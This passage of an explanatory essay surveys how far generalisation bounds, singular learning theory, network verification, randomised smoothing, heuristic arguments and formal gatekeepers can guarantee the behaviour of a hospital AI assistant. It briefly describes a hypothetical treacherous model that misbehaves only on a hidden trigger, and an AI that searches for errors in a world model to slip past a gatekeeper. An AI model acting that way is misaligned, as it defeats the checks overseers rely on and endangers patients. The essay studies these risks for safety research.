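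The second reply is nearly enough for the hospital, which wants to know about ordinary conversations on its wards and can sample them. But Selsam is asking what a model would do once people could no longer restrain it. No log of past conversations contains such a case, so he is like the tester who had 10,000 honest users and no impostors.

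## What theories of generalisation can and cannot promise

Every guarantee so far has come from testing a finished assistant on cases its maker held back from training. Learning theorists have long wanted a guarantee that follows from the training itself. Their main tool is the generalisation bound, a theorem that limits how much worse a trained model can do on new data from the same source than on its training data. If a strong bound applied to the hospital assistant, the maker could offer the assistant's record on millions of training conversations as evidence of how it would do on new ones from the same source.

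### Counting the models

The simplest generalisation bound puts a price on picking the model that did best on the training data.

Take a single model, fixed before anyone looks at the data, and n independent examples. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that its true error rate exceeds its observed error rate by more than g is at most e^(−2ng²). Now let a computer choose among M models after seeing the data. Its choice can be misleading by more than g only if at least one of the M models has a gap that large. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, which mathematicians call the union bound. The risk is therefore at most Me^(−2ng²). Setting this equal to a permitted failure probability d and solving for g gives

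g = √((ln M + ln(1/d)) / 2n).

Suppose engineers choose among 1,000 settings of a leak filter, using 10,000 labelled conversations. With d at 5%, the gap is at most 2.2 percentage points, compared with 1.2 for a setting fixed in advance. Choosing among a million settings raises this limit only to 2.9 points, because it depends on the logarithm of M. If the chosen setting makes no mistakes, the same reasoning applied to the rule of three bounds its error rate at (ln M + ln(1/d))/n. With 1,000 settings that is 0.1%, compared with 0.03% for a setting fixed in advance. For a small component like this filter, the hospital can therefore get a usable bound from learning theory without a separate test.

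A language model is one choice among vastly more. Suppose its maker can compress it to a file of B bits, in a format fixed before training. There are only 2ᴮ such files, so ln M is B ln 2. With probability at least 1 − d, the gap is at most

√((B ln 2 + ln(1/d)) / 2n).

The formula also holds when files differ in length, as long as no file is the beginning of another. Each model then gets a share of the permitted failure probability, with smaller shares for longer files. For a model of 2 billion bits, or 250 megabytes, the formula gives the following results.

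| Independent training examples | Largest gap between true and training error |
|---|---|
| 100 million | 2.6 |
| 10 billion | 0.26 |
| 7 trillion | 0.01 |

An error rate can't exceed 1, so a limit of 2.6, or 260%, is a vacuous bound, meaning that it is true but rules nothing out. The limit of 0.26 rules out error rates above 26%. But testing on 15,000 fresh examples would give a margin of error of 0.01 for a model of any size.

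The examples also have to be independent, but the words in a text depend on one another. After "the patient's blood", the next word is very likely to be "pressure", and a model learns much less from a thousand-word letter about one patient than from a thousand independent observations. Whole documents are closer to independent, but there are far fewer of them. Modern language models have hundreds of times more parameters than training documents, according to *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025).

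### From VC dimension to random labels

When models' parameters can take any real value, there are infinitely many models, so counting them directly fails. In 1971 Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis proposed counting the different ways a class of models can label a set of points instead. The VC dimension, named after them, is the size of the largest set that the class can label in every possible way.

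*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) uses the example of predicting whether a mango is good from its colour and softness. Each mango is a point on a plot, and each model is a straight line that separates the mangoes predicted to be good from the rest. Lines can divide three suitably placed points in all eight possible ways, but they cannot divide any four points in all sixteen, so the VC dimension is 3. The number of parameters can be a poor guide to the VC dimension. For example, the curves sin(αx) have a single parameter, α, but an infinite VC dimension.

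If the VC dimension is finite, with enough examples the training error is probably close to the true error for every model in the class at once, whatever the source of the data. Theorists call this uniform convergence. It supports the traditional advice to keep the class of models small, or to accept a somewhat worse fit to get a simpler class.

People who train neural networks ignore this advice, and the networks generalise well anyway. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang and colleagues assigned random labels to the images in collections such as CIFAR-10, which has small photographs in ten classes. This left no relationship between image and label to learn. With the training settings unchanged, the networks still fitted the random labels perfectly, but on new CIFAR-10 images their error was 90%, the same as guessing.

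A bound that depends only on the network's design, its training method and the number of examples must hold for both the random and the real labels. The gap was 90 points with random labels, so no such bound can guarantee a gap of less than 90 points with real labels, even though the network did well on those. Deep networks can still generalise, but the experiment shows that bounds based on the architecture alone are usually too weak, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook treatment of the theory, explains.

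An older approach takes the trained model into account. David McAllester introduced PAC-Bayes bounds in the late 1990s (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"). Before seeing the data, the analyst spreads a total weight of 1 over all possible models. This spread is the prior. Training then leads to a narrower spread, the posterior, and the bound gets looser as the distance between the two grows. Suppose the prior for one parameter is uniform from 0 to 1, and any value between 0.3 and 0.4 works equally well. The distance is then ln 10, or about 3.3 bits, because the posterior doesn't have to specify further decimal places that make no difference.

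In 2017 Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy used this approach to obtain the first non-vacuous bounds for deep networks, on images of handwritten digits. By 2022 other researchers had shown with 95% confidence that a network with millions of parameters had an error rate of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10.

Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Zico Kolter argued in 2019 that improving the older bounds might never be enough. They constructed cases in which gradient descent, the usual training method, finds an accurate classifier, but uniform convergence gives a vacuous bound even when it covers only the accurate classifiers that training would produce. For each such classifier there is another, equally plausible training set on which it gets nearly everything wrong, and a uniform bound has to cover that combination too.

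Sterkenburg and colleagues give a simpler argument for data with noisy labels. If 10% of the labels are unpredictable, every model has a true error of at least 10%. A model that fits all its training labels has zero training error, so the gap between the two errors is at least 10 percentage points however much data there is. This argument shows only that the gap can't shrink to zero. It doesn't rule out a guarantee that the gap is at most 10 points, which would still be informative.

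### Bounds for language models

Language models posed two further problems: they were very large, and their loss on a word had no upper limit, because the word's probability could be arbitrarily close to zero. Hoeffding's inequality needs quantities with a fixed range. In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023) limited the loss by mixing a small amount of random guessing into the predictions. If a tenth of the prediction is a uniform guess among 50,000 words, no word has a probability below one in 500,000, and the loss can't exceed about 13.1. They also compressed the models drastically to reduce their size. This gave the first non-vacuous bounds for pretrained language models, some with nearly a billion parameters, but the compressed models wrote poor text.

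In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, Lotfi, Kuang and Amos (2024) found a way to treat each word, instead of each document, as a data point. At each point in a text, they take the model's average loss over all the words that could come next and subtract its loss on the word that actually does. The average of this difference is zero whatever came before, like a gambler's winnings in a fair game. Mathematicians call the running total of these differences a martingale, and inequalities much like Hoeffding's apply to it even though the words depend on one another. With so many more data points, the method needed much less compression, and it produced non-vacuous bounds for models as large as LLaMA2-70B, which people were using at the time.

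The bound obtained by counting words limits the average loss when somebody redraws the next word after a passage in the training text. It doesn't limit the loss on new passages, such as those a hospital's patients will write.

Finzi and colleagues improved the method in 2025 and gave a typical calculation. For a model stored at 3 bits per parameter and trained on 20 words per parameter, with a vocabulary of 50,000, the gap is at most about 1.8. Of this, 1.2 comes from the size of the compressed model and 0.5 from mixing in random guesses. The training loss itself is about 2.

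| | Loss per word | Typical probability given to the right word |
|---|---|---|
| On the training data | 2 | 14% |
| Guaranteed by the bound | 3.8 | 2% |
| Random guessing | 10.8 | 0.002% |

The guarantee is far better than guessing and far worse than what the model probably achieves.

A shorter description of the model gives a better bound. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model through its training instead of its parameters. A "student" model generates candidate passages of text, and a "teacher" model, which trains on real data, selects one for the student to learn from. Anyone who has the untrained student and the same stream of random numbers can rebuild the trained student from the list of selections. Recording a selection takes about 10 bits if there are 1,024 candidates, and hardly any if the student already writes much as the teacher does.

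For models trained on about 20 words per parameter, the description takes about one bit per parameter. For models with about a billion parameters, the resulting bounds are tighter than those from storing each parameter in 4 bits, even generously assuming that 4-bit storage loses no accuracy. The bounds also tighten as models grow, because larger models need fewer bits per parameter. If that trend continued indefinitely, the guaranteed limit on the generalisation gap would shrink towards zero.

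The guarantee applies only to the student, not to the teacher, so a developer who wanted to rely on it would have to deploy the student. Qiu and colleagues calculate the length of the description without producing it, because writing it out could take impractically long. This is legitimate because the bound uses only the length.

### Whether the bounds explain anything

Wilson (2025), who co-authored several of the language-model bounds, argues in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that theorists never needed to rethink generalisation. He recommends allowing a very flexible class of models, with a mild preference for simple ones. His example is a polynomial with powers up to x¹⁵⁰ and a penalty that rises with the power. Fitted to points on a line, it reduces to the line, because higher powers would increase the penalty without improving the fit. It can also fit pure noise perfectly.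 So neural networks aren't the only models that can fit noise and still generalise well on real data.

Compression bounds also pass the test that the older bounds failed. A network that has memorised n random labels in ten classes must typically contain log₂ 10, or about 3.32, bits per label. Putting B = 3.32n into the formula gives a bound on the gap of at least √(ln 10 / 2), or about 107%, whatever the value of n. The bound is therefore vacuous for this network, as it should be, but it can still be informative for a network that learned real labels and compresses well.

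Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that Wilson's account leaves a gap. The classical theorems concern the simplicity of a class of models, which has a precise meaning, while the newer explanations rely on the simplicity of an individual model. An individual model's simplicity depends on the language used to describe it, since a function with a short description in one code may have a long one in another. They accept that compression bounds are valid but point out that the bounds are tight only if the models that fit the data happen to have short descriptions in the chosen code. The claim that real data have this kind of structure is a substantial assumption about the world, and calling it "Occam's razor" doesn't justify it.

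Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues (2025), in *How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?*, reach a similar conclusion by calculation. For most PAC-Bayes bounds, the best possible guarantee depends only on how much of the prior's weight lies on models that do well on the data. Researchers often get a good prior by training it on part of the data. The resulting bound is usually close to the one they would have got by stopping there and testing on the rest of the data.

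In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) think that neural networks generalise better than the classical theories can guarantee or explain. They prefer accurate predictions of average behaviour to rigorous worst-case bounds, and they hope for a theory like the mechanics of physics, built from solvable cases and simple empirical laws.

Random labels don't contradict the old theorems, as Wilson says, but his critics are right that a short file found after training doesn't explain why training found it. Wilson himself calls it an open question why larger networks favour simpler solutions, and Finzi and colleagues concede that they can't say why their models contain so little information. This gap matters less to somebody who only wants a guarantee, because a short file gives a valid bound whether or not anybody knows why it is short, provided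 the maker fixed the code in advance.

### Simplicity as volume

Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory avoids part of this objection. Its measure of simplicity stays the same under smooth changes in how the parameters are written, and a theorem connects that measure to generalisation.

Let K(w) be the extra loss from using parameters w instead of the true probabilities. As ε shrinks, the volume of parameter settings with K(w) at most ε shrinks roughly like ε^λ, where λ is called the learning coefficient. A small λ means that this volume shrinks slowly, so many settings still qualify when ε is small.

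With K = a² + b², the good settings form a disc of area πε, so λ is 1. This is the regular case, in which λ is always half the number of parameters. Levine contrasts it with K = a²b² on the square where a and b run from −1 to 1. A loss like this can arise when a network multiplies its input by a and then by b, and the right answer is always zero. Either parameter can then take any value as long as the other is zero, so the best settings form a cross instead of a point. Near the cross, |ab| is at most √ε, and the area of that region is

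4√ε(1 + ½ ln(1/ε)).

The power of ε is now 1/2, and there is also a logarithm. In Watanabe's theory, the logarithm is described by a second number, the multiplicity m, which is 2 here and 1 in the regular case. At ε = 0.0001, the good region has an area of 0.22, about 700 times that of the disc. Real networks have many directions in which the parameters can change without changing the output.

The learning coefficient matters because of what happens in Bayesian learning, which keeps every parameter setting and weights each one by how well it predicted the data. Watanabe's free energy, F, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the whole weighted collection gave to the data in advance. For n examples,

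F = nS + λ ln n − (m − 1) ln ln n + a bounded remainder.

Here S is the average loss that the true probabilities would have had on the same data. The term λ ln n arises because, after n examples, the data have more or less ruled out settings with an extra loss much above 1/n. The remaining volume is about n^(−λ), ignoring the logarithmic factor, and the negative logarithm of n^(−λ) is λ ln n. The theorem also implies that the expected extra loss on a new example is about λ/n. A regular model with a million parameters has a λ of 500,000, so with 10 million examples its expected extra loss would be 0.05. If λ were 5,000 instead, the expected extra loss would be 0.0005.

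Nobody can work out λ by hand for a large network, so researchers estimate a local version around the solution that training reached. They run gradient descent from that solution, adding random noise at a strength the theory prescribes and keeping the parameters close to where they started. They then divide the average rise in total loss on n examples by ln n. With a million examples and an average rise of 6,900, the estimate is 6,900/13.8, or 500. If the loss rises only a little, many nearby parameter settings fit the data almost as well, and the solution is simple in this sense.

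### The safety case for singular learning theory

Daniel Murfet and Susan Wei, who helped organise the Sydney focus period, are among those who think that AI safety needs this theory. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025), which Murfet and Wei co-wrote, starts from the fact that two networks can do equally well on the training data by different internal methods and then behave differently elsewhere. Most ways of making models safe work by changing what they train on. Developers therefore need to know how data shape a model's internal methods, and at present they mostly don't.

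Bayesian learning shows how this could go wrong even with perfect training data. Suppose one region of parameters contains a simple rule that is slightly wrong and another contains the intended rule, which is more complex. Each region's free energy is roughly n times its loss plus λ ln n, and the learner prefers whichever is lower. It will prefer the simple rule as long as

n / ln n < (difference in λ) / (difference in loss).

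Suppose the hospital assistant could learn either to check whether a user is entitled to a record or to use a shortcut and just respond to ward abbreviations. If the shortcut's λ is lower by 100 and its loss is higher by 0.001, Bayesian learning would favour the shortcut until there were about 1.4 million examples. If the two rules fit the training data equally well, it would never come to favour the intended rule. In that case, a difference of only 1 in λ would put the odds in favour of the shortcut at roughly a million to one after a million examples, and collecting more data of the same kind would increase those odds.

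Some evidence suggests that real training behaves similarly. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite a study of small transformers, the kind of network behind language models. Training first approached a general solution with a low estimated coefficient λ, then moved to a memorising solution with a higher one. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) extends the theory to agents that learn from rewards. In a small grid world, sudden improvements in performance came with sudden rises in the coefficient. *Patterning* (2026) treats the coefficient as a target, to try to influence which of several equally accurate solutions training finds.

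Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues discuss two obvious objections. The first is that trial and error has worked so far. They reply that it also worked for steam engines until engineers pushed them to extreme pressures and accidents made thermodynamics necessary. The second is that understanding large networks may be hopeless. They point to recent success in finding interpretable structure inside language models, but admit that the degree of understanding needed for safety may be out of reach. The steam engine analogy supports research into the theory, but it is not evidence that this particular theory will do for AI what thermodynamics did for steam engines.

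A more serious difficulty is that Watanabe's theorem concerns Bayesian learning, but developers train networks by gradient descent, which follows a single path through the parameters and may stop somewhere Bayesian learning would not favour. Levine treats the connection between Bayesian learning and gradient descent as an open problem even for deep linear networks, which only multiply matrices. Such a network can learn in stages, pausing for long periods at points where the loss is flat but could still fall in some direction. The local coefficient isn't defined at those points, so the first task is to find the right quantity to measure there.

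Even if gradient descent did prefer a small λ, the simplest solution might not be the intended one. In the shortcut example, simplicity causes the harm. Nobody knows whether simple solutions are easier for people to understand, either. Levine asks whether the simplest exact solutions for adding remainders always use the tidy wave patterns that researchers have found inside trained networks. This is unknown even for remainders after division by 5, in a network with nine hidden units. Watanabe himself writes in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework* (2024) that checking the parameters of such a model can't establish whether it has learned what its designer intended, because a parameter has no unique role.

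### What a tight bound leaves out

Even if theorists closed these gaps and proved that a model's average loss on new text was almost exactly its training loss, the result would not rule out rare failures at the hospital. If the assistant's loss per word were 5 higher than usual in one conversation in 10,000, its average loss would rise by only about 0.0005. The best worked example for language models allows a gap of 1.8 between training loss and average loss on new text.

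Bounding the leak rate directly would be no easier. If a model of 2 billion bits never leaked in training, its maker would need 4.6 trillion independent, correctly labelled training conversations to show that it leaks in at most three conversations in 10,000. A fresh test could show the same with 10,000 conversations without a leak. The bound from training data needs far more conversations because it has to allow for every model that training might have chosen, not just the one being tested.

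Low loss is also different from safe behaviour. A model has a low loss if it perfectly predicts a transcript, even one in which a clerk reads out a stranger's diagnosis. Finzi and colleagues say that bounding the quality of the text a model generates may be more relevant than bounding its loss on text that people wrote. The existing bounds also concern the first stage of training, but developers teach rules about patient records mostly in later stages. When those stages use reinforcement learning, the model's actions help determine its next training data, so the examples no longer come independently from a fixed source.

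The hospital would also have to allow for distribution shift, as it must with its test results, and that allowance could easily be larger than the bound.

*Alignment via Generalization* (2026) tries to extend learning theory to generalisation across requirements, which safety needs. In its framework, Aligned-PAC, each requirement has its own loss, source of examples and acceptable level of loss, and the aim is to find how many requirements from a family a learner must see before it does well on the rest. Suppose the hospital listed thousands of situations in which somebody might ask for a record, and drew at random 300 that were not used in training. If the assistant handled all 300 acceptably, the hospital could conclude by the rule of three, with 95% confidence, that the assistant fails in at most 1% of the listed situations. The result would not cover situations that nobody had thought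 to list, because they could not be among the 300.

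## Proofs and certificates about particular networks and systems

A proof about one finished network can cover inputs that nobody has tested or thought of, as long as the whole set of inputs has a mathematical description. Researchers call a computed guarantee of this kind a certificate.

### Checking infinitely many inputs at once

Many networks consist largely of neurons that apply a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0. Take a tiny network with two such neurons. Its input x can be any number from −1 to 1, and its output is

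y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

Suppose somebody wants to prove that y never exceeds 1.5 when x lies between −1 and 1. A verifier can't try every x, but it can compute bounds for the whole range at once. Each neuron outputs a value between 0 and 1, so their sum lies between 0 and 2. This interval bound is true but too loose to prove the claim, because it allows both neurons to reach 1 together, and no single x makes that happen.

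Splitting the range of x into two cases solves the problem. If x is between −1 and 0, the first neuron gives 0 and the second gives at most 1. If x is between 0 and 1, the first gives at most 1 and the second gives 0. In both cases y is at most 1, which proves the claim. If the claim had been that y never exceeds 0.9, the verifier would have found a counterexample at x = 1.

Each neuron that could be either on or off can double the number of cases, so 50 of them could produce about 10¹⁵, and the general problem is NP-hard. Good verifiers therefore tighten the bounds before they split the problem into cases. For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is at most the linear function (x + 1)/2, and ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. Adding the two bounds cancels x and proves that y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) is at most 1 without any splitting.

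### How large a network verifiers can handle

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how thirteen verifiers did on problems like this. Each problem consisted of a network, a set of inputs, a claim about the outputs and a time limit. A typical claim was that an image classifier keeps its answer if no pixel changes by more than 1/255 of the brightness scale. The winner, α,β-CROWN, relies on straight-line bounds like those above. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving 1,982 claims and finding counterexamples to 1,182.

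| Networks | Parameters | Problems the winner settled |
|---|---|---|
| Filters that classify sentences | about 4,000 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 of 200 |
| Image classifiers with 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
| VGG-16, an older image classifier | 138 million | 18 of 18 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The transformers were among the smallest networks and among the hardest to verify, partly because the people who set those problems had removed the easy ones, and partly because transformers multiply varying quantities together, which makes straight-line bounds looser. Language models are transformers too, and the largest have a trillion parameters or more, about 7,000 times as many as VGG-16. The claims in these verification problems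 also mostly concern small changes to one particular image, whereas the hospital wants to know about every message anybody might send.

Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this lowers its accuracy. One classifier in the competition got 83.5% of ordinary test images right, and a verifier could certify correct answers for 66.0% of them when each pixel could move by 2/255. For a similar network trained to withstand changes of 8/255, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%.

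A certificate is also only as reliable as the program that computed it. Eight of the thirteen verifiers lost points for at least one wrong or unsupported answer. The winner had one such answer, and the worst total, 955, came largely from a bug in how one program wrote out its counterexamples. A verifier called ACT received full marks for reporting that all 200 claims about the vision transformers were true, although the winner proved only 123 of them and the organisers had penalised ten of ACT's answers elsewhere. Rounding is another problem, because many verifiers reason about exact numbers and real computers round them. Ladner and colleagues want verifiers eventually to supply proofs that an independent program could check.

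That would matter more as AI writes more of these tools. Two researchers at Stony Brook University made the runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. It settled 3,108 problems without a penalty.

### Certificates from random noise

Randomised smoothing works for classifiers of any size, because the tester only has to run the network, not look inside it. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved the standard theorem in 2019. The tester adds random noise to an input many times, runs the classifier on each noisy copy and takes the most common answer. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise and p the probability of the most common answer. The majority answer then stays the same for every input within a distance of

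σ × Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. If σ is 0.5 and p is 99%, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and the radius is about 1.16.

The formula comes from the worst possible classifier, the one for which moving the input in one direction loses the majority fastest. With normally distributed noise, this classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to that direction. Moving the input a distance r towards the boundary lowers the majority's share from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), which reaches one half when r equals the radius in the formula.

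The tester has to estimate p from a sample, so the certificate comes with a confidence level. If all of 10,000 noisy copies get the same answer, the rule of three gives a lower bound of 99.97% for p, and the radius is 1.72. A million unanimous copies raise the radius only to 2.26. The guarantee covers the majority vote, not the original classifier, so the hospital would have to run the whole vote every time it used the system.

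To get a distance such as 1.16 between two pictures, you square the change in each pixel, add the squares and take the square root. Text has no such natural distance, so a certificate usually covers small changes to a word's embedding, the list of numbers a network first turns it into. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) computed a different kind of certificate for GPT-2, a language model from 2019 with 124 million parameters. They certified which word particular components in the first layer attend to most. At the smallest disturbance, one component kept its target in all 60 test sentences, while another, which earlier researchers had given the same role, did so in only 1.7% of cases. That is a real discovery about the model, but even the larger disturbances they used, 0.001 to 0.002, were only 3 to 7% of the distance to the nearest replacement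 word, so the certificates don't cover any other sentence.

For deeper layers, Zhang and colleagues rely on a sampled error estimate multiplied by a safety factor. They checked 50 inputs to GPT-2 and found no violations. Even if the inputs were independent draws, the rule of three would allow a failure rate of up to about 6%, so this part is statistical evidence, not a proof.

The verification competition tested sentence filters in a more useful way. The people who built the test wrote many rewordings of each sentence, computed their embeddings, and drew the smallest box that contained them all. The verifier then had to show that the filter gave the right answer everywhere in the box. It found counterexamples in 662 of 1,080 boxes, but a counterexample is a point in the embedding space and may not correspond to any sentence. A proof, in turn, may not cover a rewording that nobody thought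 of, because its embedding may lie outside the box.

Counting changed words doesn't solve the problem either. "You may read him the file" and "You may not read him the file" differ by one word, but the hospital's filter should treat them differently. Two requests for the same record may have no words in common.

### Proofs that use an explanation

Smoothing treats the network as a black box. In 2024 Jason Gross and colleagues instead tried using an explanation of how a network works to shorten a proof about it. They trained small transformers to find the largest of several numbers. With four numbers, each with 64 possible values, there are 64⁴, or 16.8 million, possible inputs, and running the network on all of them proves its exact accuracy. But each additional number multiplies the number of inputs by 64.

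These networks attend mostly to the largest number and copy whatever they attend to. A proof can therefore track the largest number and the worst interference the others could cause, without checking every combination. The number of cases is then on the order of 64³, about 262,000, or fewer. Gross and colleagues tried 102 such proof strategies on 151 networks. Shorter proofs tended to guarantee less accuracy, but more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds on accuracy, so the bound could be used to measure the quality of the explanation.

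Wilson Wu and colleagues, including Gross, used it that way later in 2024 on networks that had learned to combine elements of a mathematical group. Two published explanations of how such networks work conflicted, and neither yielded a useful bound. Proofs based on a new explanation took about a thirtieth of the time needed to check every input, and they guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. Chun Hei Yip and colleagues obtained bounds for part of a network that adds remainders, after working out that this part approximates an integral by a sum.

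All of these are toy networks, and Gross and colleagues found a reason to expect trouble with bigger ones. A trained network never follows the tidy explanation exactly. It deviates in many small ways that have no pattern, and a proof has to cover the worst case, where all the deviations add up. If there are 100 of them, each up to 0.01 in size, the proof must allow for a total error of 1. If they are unrelated, the total will usually be 0.1 or less.

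### Arguments between proof and sampling

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), the nonprofit where Wu and Hilton studied rare outputs, wants to use that difference. It looks for what it calls heuristic arguments, which treat quantities as unrelated until someone finds a reason to think otherwise. Unlike a proof, such an argument can turn out to be wrong, but it doesn't have to allow for the possibility that 100 tiny errors combine in the worst possible way.

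The two-neuron network shows how to estimate an average output without running any inputs. Suppose x follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. By the formula for that distribution, each neuron's average output is 0.399, so the average of y is 0.798. Estimating that average from random inputs would take about 360,000 of them to get the standard error down to 0.001.

Since 2025 ARC has organised its research around doing better than random sampling, according to 4o4 AI's *Competing with sampling*. In 2026 its researchers did this for networks with many layers but random parameters. Their method uses the mean, variance and a few finer corrections for the numbers in one layer to calculate the same quantities for the next. When the layers are wide enough, it reaches a given accuracy with much less computation than sampling. ARC has since opened a contest, with at least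 $100,000 in prizes, to estimate the average output of random networks with eight layers of 256 neurons.

*ARC's research agenda*, a July 2026 critique by a mathematician moving into AI safety, accepts the mathematics but doubts its connection to safety. The author discloses that a training programme rejected their application to work with ARC. One objection is that ARC's method can also speed up training, so the clearest result so far helps capabilities at least as much as safety. Another is that ARC is willing to learn about a model's inputs by sampling them because nobody has optimised the world to fool us, even though many of those inputs now come from other AI systems that people have optimised.

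The critique also draws on David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC until early 2025 and gives its full plan almost no chance of success. He reports that ARC's own researchers usually put the chance at 10 to 20%. His *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* argues that some of what a network learns has no explanation. For example, the word "Obama" often follows "Barack", and that is simply a fact about the world. It is therefore unclear how an automatic search for explanations would determine when to stop. Matolcsi's harder objection concerns rare events. A treacherous model might misbehave only when a message contains the factors of a particular 617-digit number. Any reasonable estimate of the probability of misbehavior would be practically zero, yet the model would misbehave as soon as somebody supplied the factors.

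A commenter who had returned to ARC replied in 2026 that it now has much clearer and more falsifiable answers to most of his questions. The published result doesn't test those answers, though they may be good. It covers networks with random parameters, where assuming that things are unrelated should work best. These networks also haven't been trained, and training is where a dangerous behavior would come from.

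### Guaranteed safety for a whole system

Other researchers try to prove claims mainly about the effects of an AI's actions, rather than about its network. In *Mathematics for Safe AI*, Dalrymple (2023) proposed combining scientific models of the world with mathematical proofs. In 2024 he and many co-authors, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, developed this into a framework they called guaranteed safe AI. It has three parts: a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings; a specification of which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which checks a proof that the AI's actions meet the specification in that model.

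Suppose the hospital lets an AI system set the rate of a drug drip. The world model is a standard equation from pharmacology, in which c is the amount of drug in each litre of blood, R is the rate of the drip, and k is the patient's clearance (the volume of blood the body clears of the drug each hour). The equation implies that c rises when R is greater than kc and falls when R is less. The specification is that c must never exceed 12 milligrams per litre. Doctors tell the engineers that k is at least 4 litres an hour.

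At the limit of 12, the patient's body removes at least 4 × 12, or 48, milligrams an hour. So if the drip never delivers more than 48, and c starts below 12, c can't cross the limit. This one inequality, checked at the limit, covers every possible course of treatment. The engineers can now put a short program between the AI and the pump to block any rate above 48. Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the framework, calls such a program a formal gatekeeper. The whole approach is attractive because nobody has to understand the AI.

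Suppose a patient has failing kidneys and a clearance of 2. At 48 milligrams an hour, the drug level rises towards 24, twice the limit. The proof is valid, but the world model was wrong about this patient.

### Whether anyone can model the world well enough

Andrew Dickson objected in 2024 that a proof about a physical system really applies to a symbolic description of it. That description may be very good for a pump. For the threats that worry people most, such as an AI designing a pathogen, it would have to include human biology, and nobody has a complete set of rules for that. Even with the rules, somebody would have to measure the state of a particular body in impossible detail. Dickson also pointed out that a guarantee about a machine lasts only as long as nobody tampers with it, so the machine must be inspected continually.

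Tegmark and Omohundro argued in 2023 that engineers don't need to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design systems to be provable. Omohundro also notes that engineers rarely model anything from the bottom up. A chip designer reasons about digital circuits, which rest on a model of the physical layout, which rests on electrodynamics. How accurate the models must be depends on the opponent. Weak models often suffice against ordinary people, but a powerful AI would look for places where they are wrong.

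The chip example works for chips because manufacturers build them to behave like the digital model and throw away the ones that don't, but patients aren't built to match a model. Omohundro's point about opponents seems to me to support Dickson's argument as much as it answers it, since an AI that searches for errors in the model makes every simplification more dangerous.

Defenders of the framework were right to expect that AI would take over the hard work of finding proofs, leaving a small, trusted program to check them. AI now writes proofs well. When Gerwin Klein and colleagues proved in 2009 that seL4, the core of an operating system, meets its specification, the work took about 20 person-years for 8,700 lines of code. If AI can do such work cheaply, many more programs will come with proofs. But even an AI that proves theorems perfectly would have shown only that the drip is safe if the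 patient's clearance is at least 4, and someone would still have to examine the patient to check that it is.

### What became of the British programme

The largest attempt to put the framework into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple launched in 2024 at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). In the revised plan from May 2026, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann describes the original aim as building consensus that developers should deploy powerful AI only behind gatekeepers. She says the programme gave up on this aim because AI progressed faster than expected and timely international agreement on gatekeepers became less likely.

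ARIA moved £18 million from training specialised AI systems to building open-source tools for modelling and proof. It cancelled a planned round of projects on physical applications and turned to cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists eight cybersecurity projects, with aims ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. Nora Ammann has taken over as director, and Dalrymple stays on as an adviser. The programme runs until the end of 2027.

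In August 2026 ARIA reorganised its research and folded the area that Dalrymple had founded into a broader one called "Trust Everything, Everywhere". ARIA says no active funding changed, so this mattered much less than the earlier change of plan, which moved the programme from the physical world to software. ARIA's stated reasons for that move were speed and politics, and it still names energy grids and clinical trials as possible demonstrations, so the move doesn't clearly vindicate Dickson. The programme hasn't produced a safety guarantee for a powerful general-purpose AI in the physical world.

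Ammann expects that as AI produces more proofs, people's trust will come to depend on the specifications and assumptions, and part of the programme aims to help people check them.

### What the hospital can prove today

Some claims on the hospital's list are within reach, and others aren't.

| Claim | Can anyone prove it now? | What the proof takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| No record reaches the model unless the logged-in user may see it | Yes | The list of permissions is right |
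| An eavesdropper can't read messages between the assistant and the record system | Yes | The keys stay secret, and the encryption is as hard to break as experts believe |
| The pump never receives a command above 48 milligrams an hour | Yes | Commands reach the pump only through the checking program |
| The patient's drug level stays below 12 | Only in the model | The patient's clearance is at least 4 |
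| The assistant never gives dangerous advice | No | |

The last claim cannot be proved, both because nobody has a full definition of dangerous advice and because no verifier can handle a network of that size. Claims about harm to the outside world can be just as hard to prove, even for simple programs. An engineer can prove that the assistant sends only well-formed appointment requests, but one of those requests might trigger an undiscovered fault in another clinic's computer. The engineer would need a description of the fault to rule that out.

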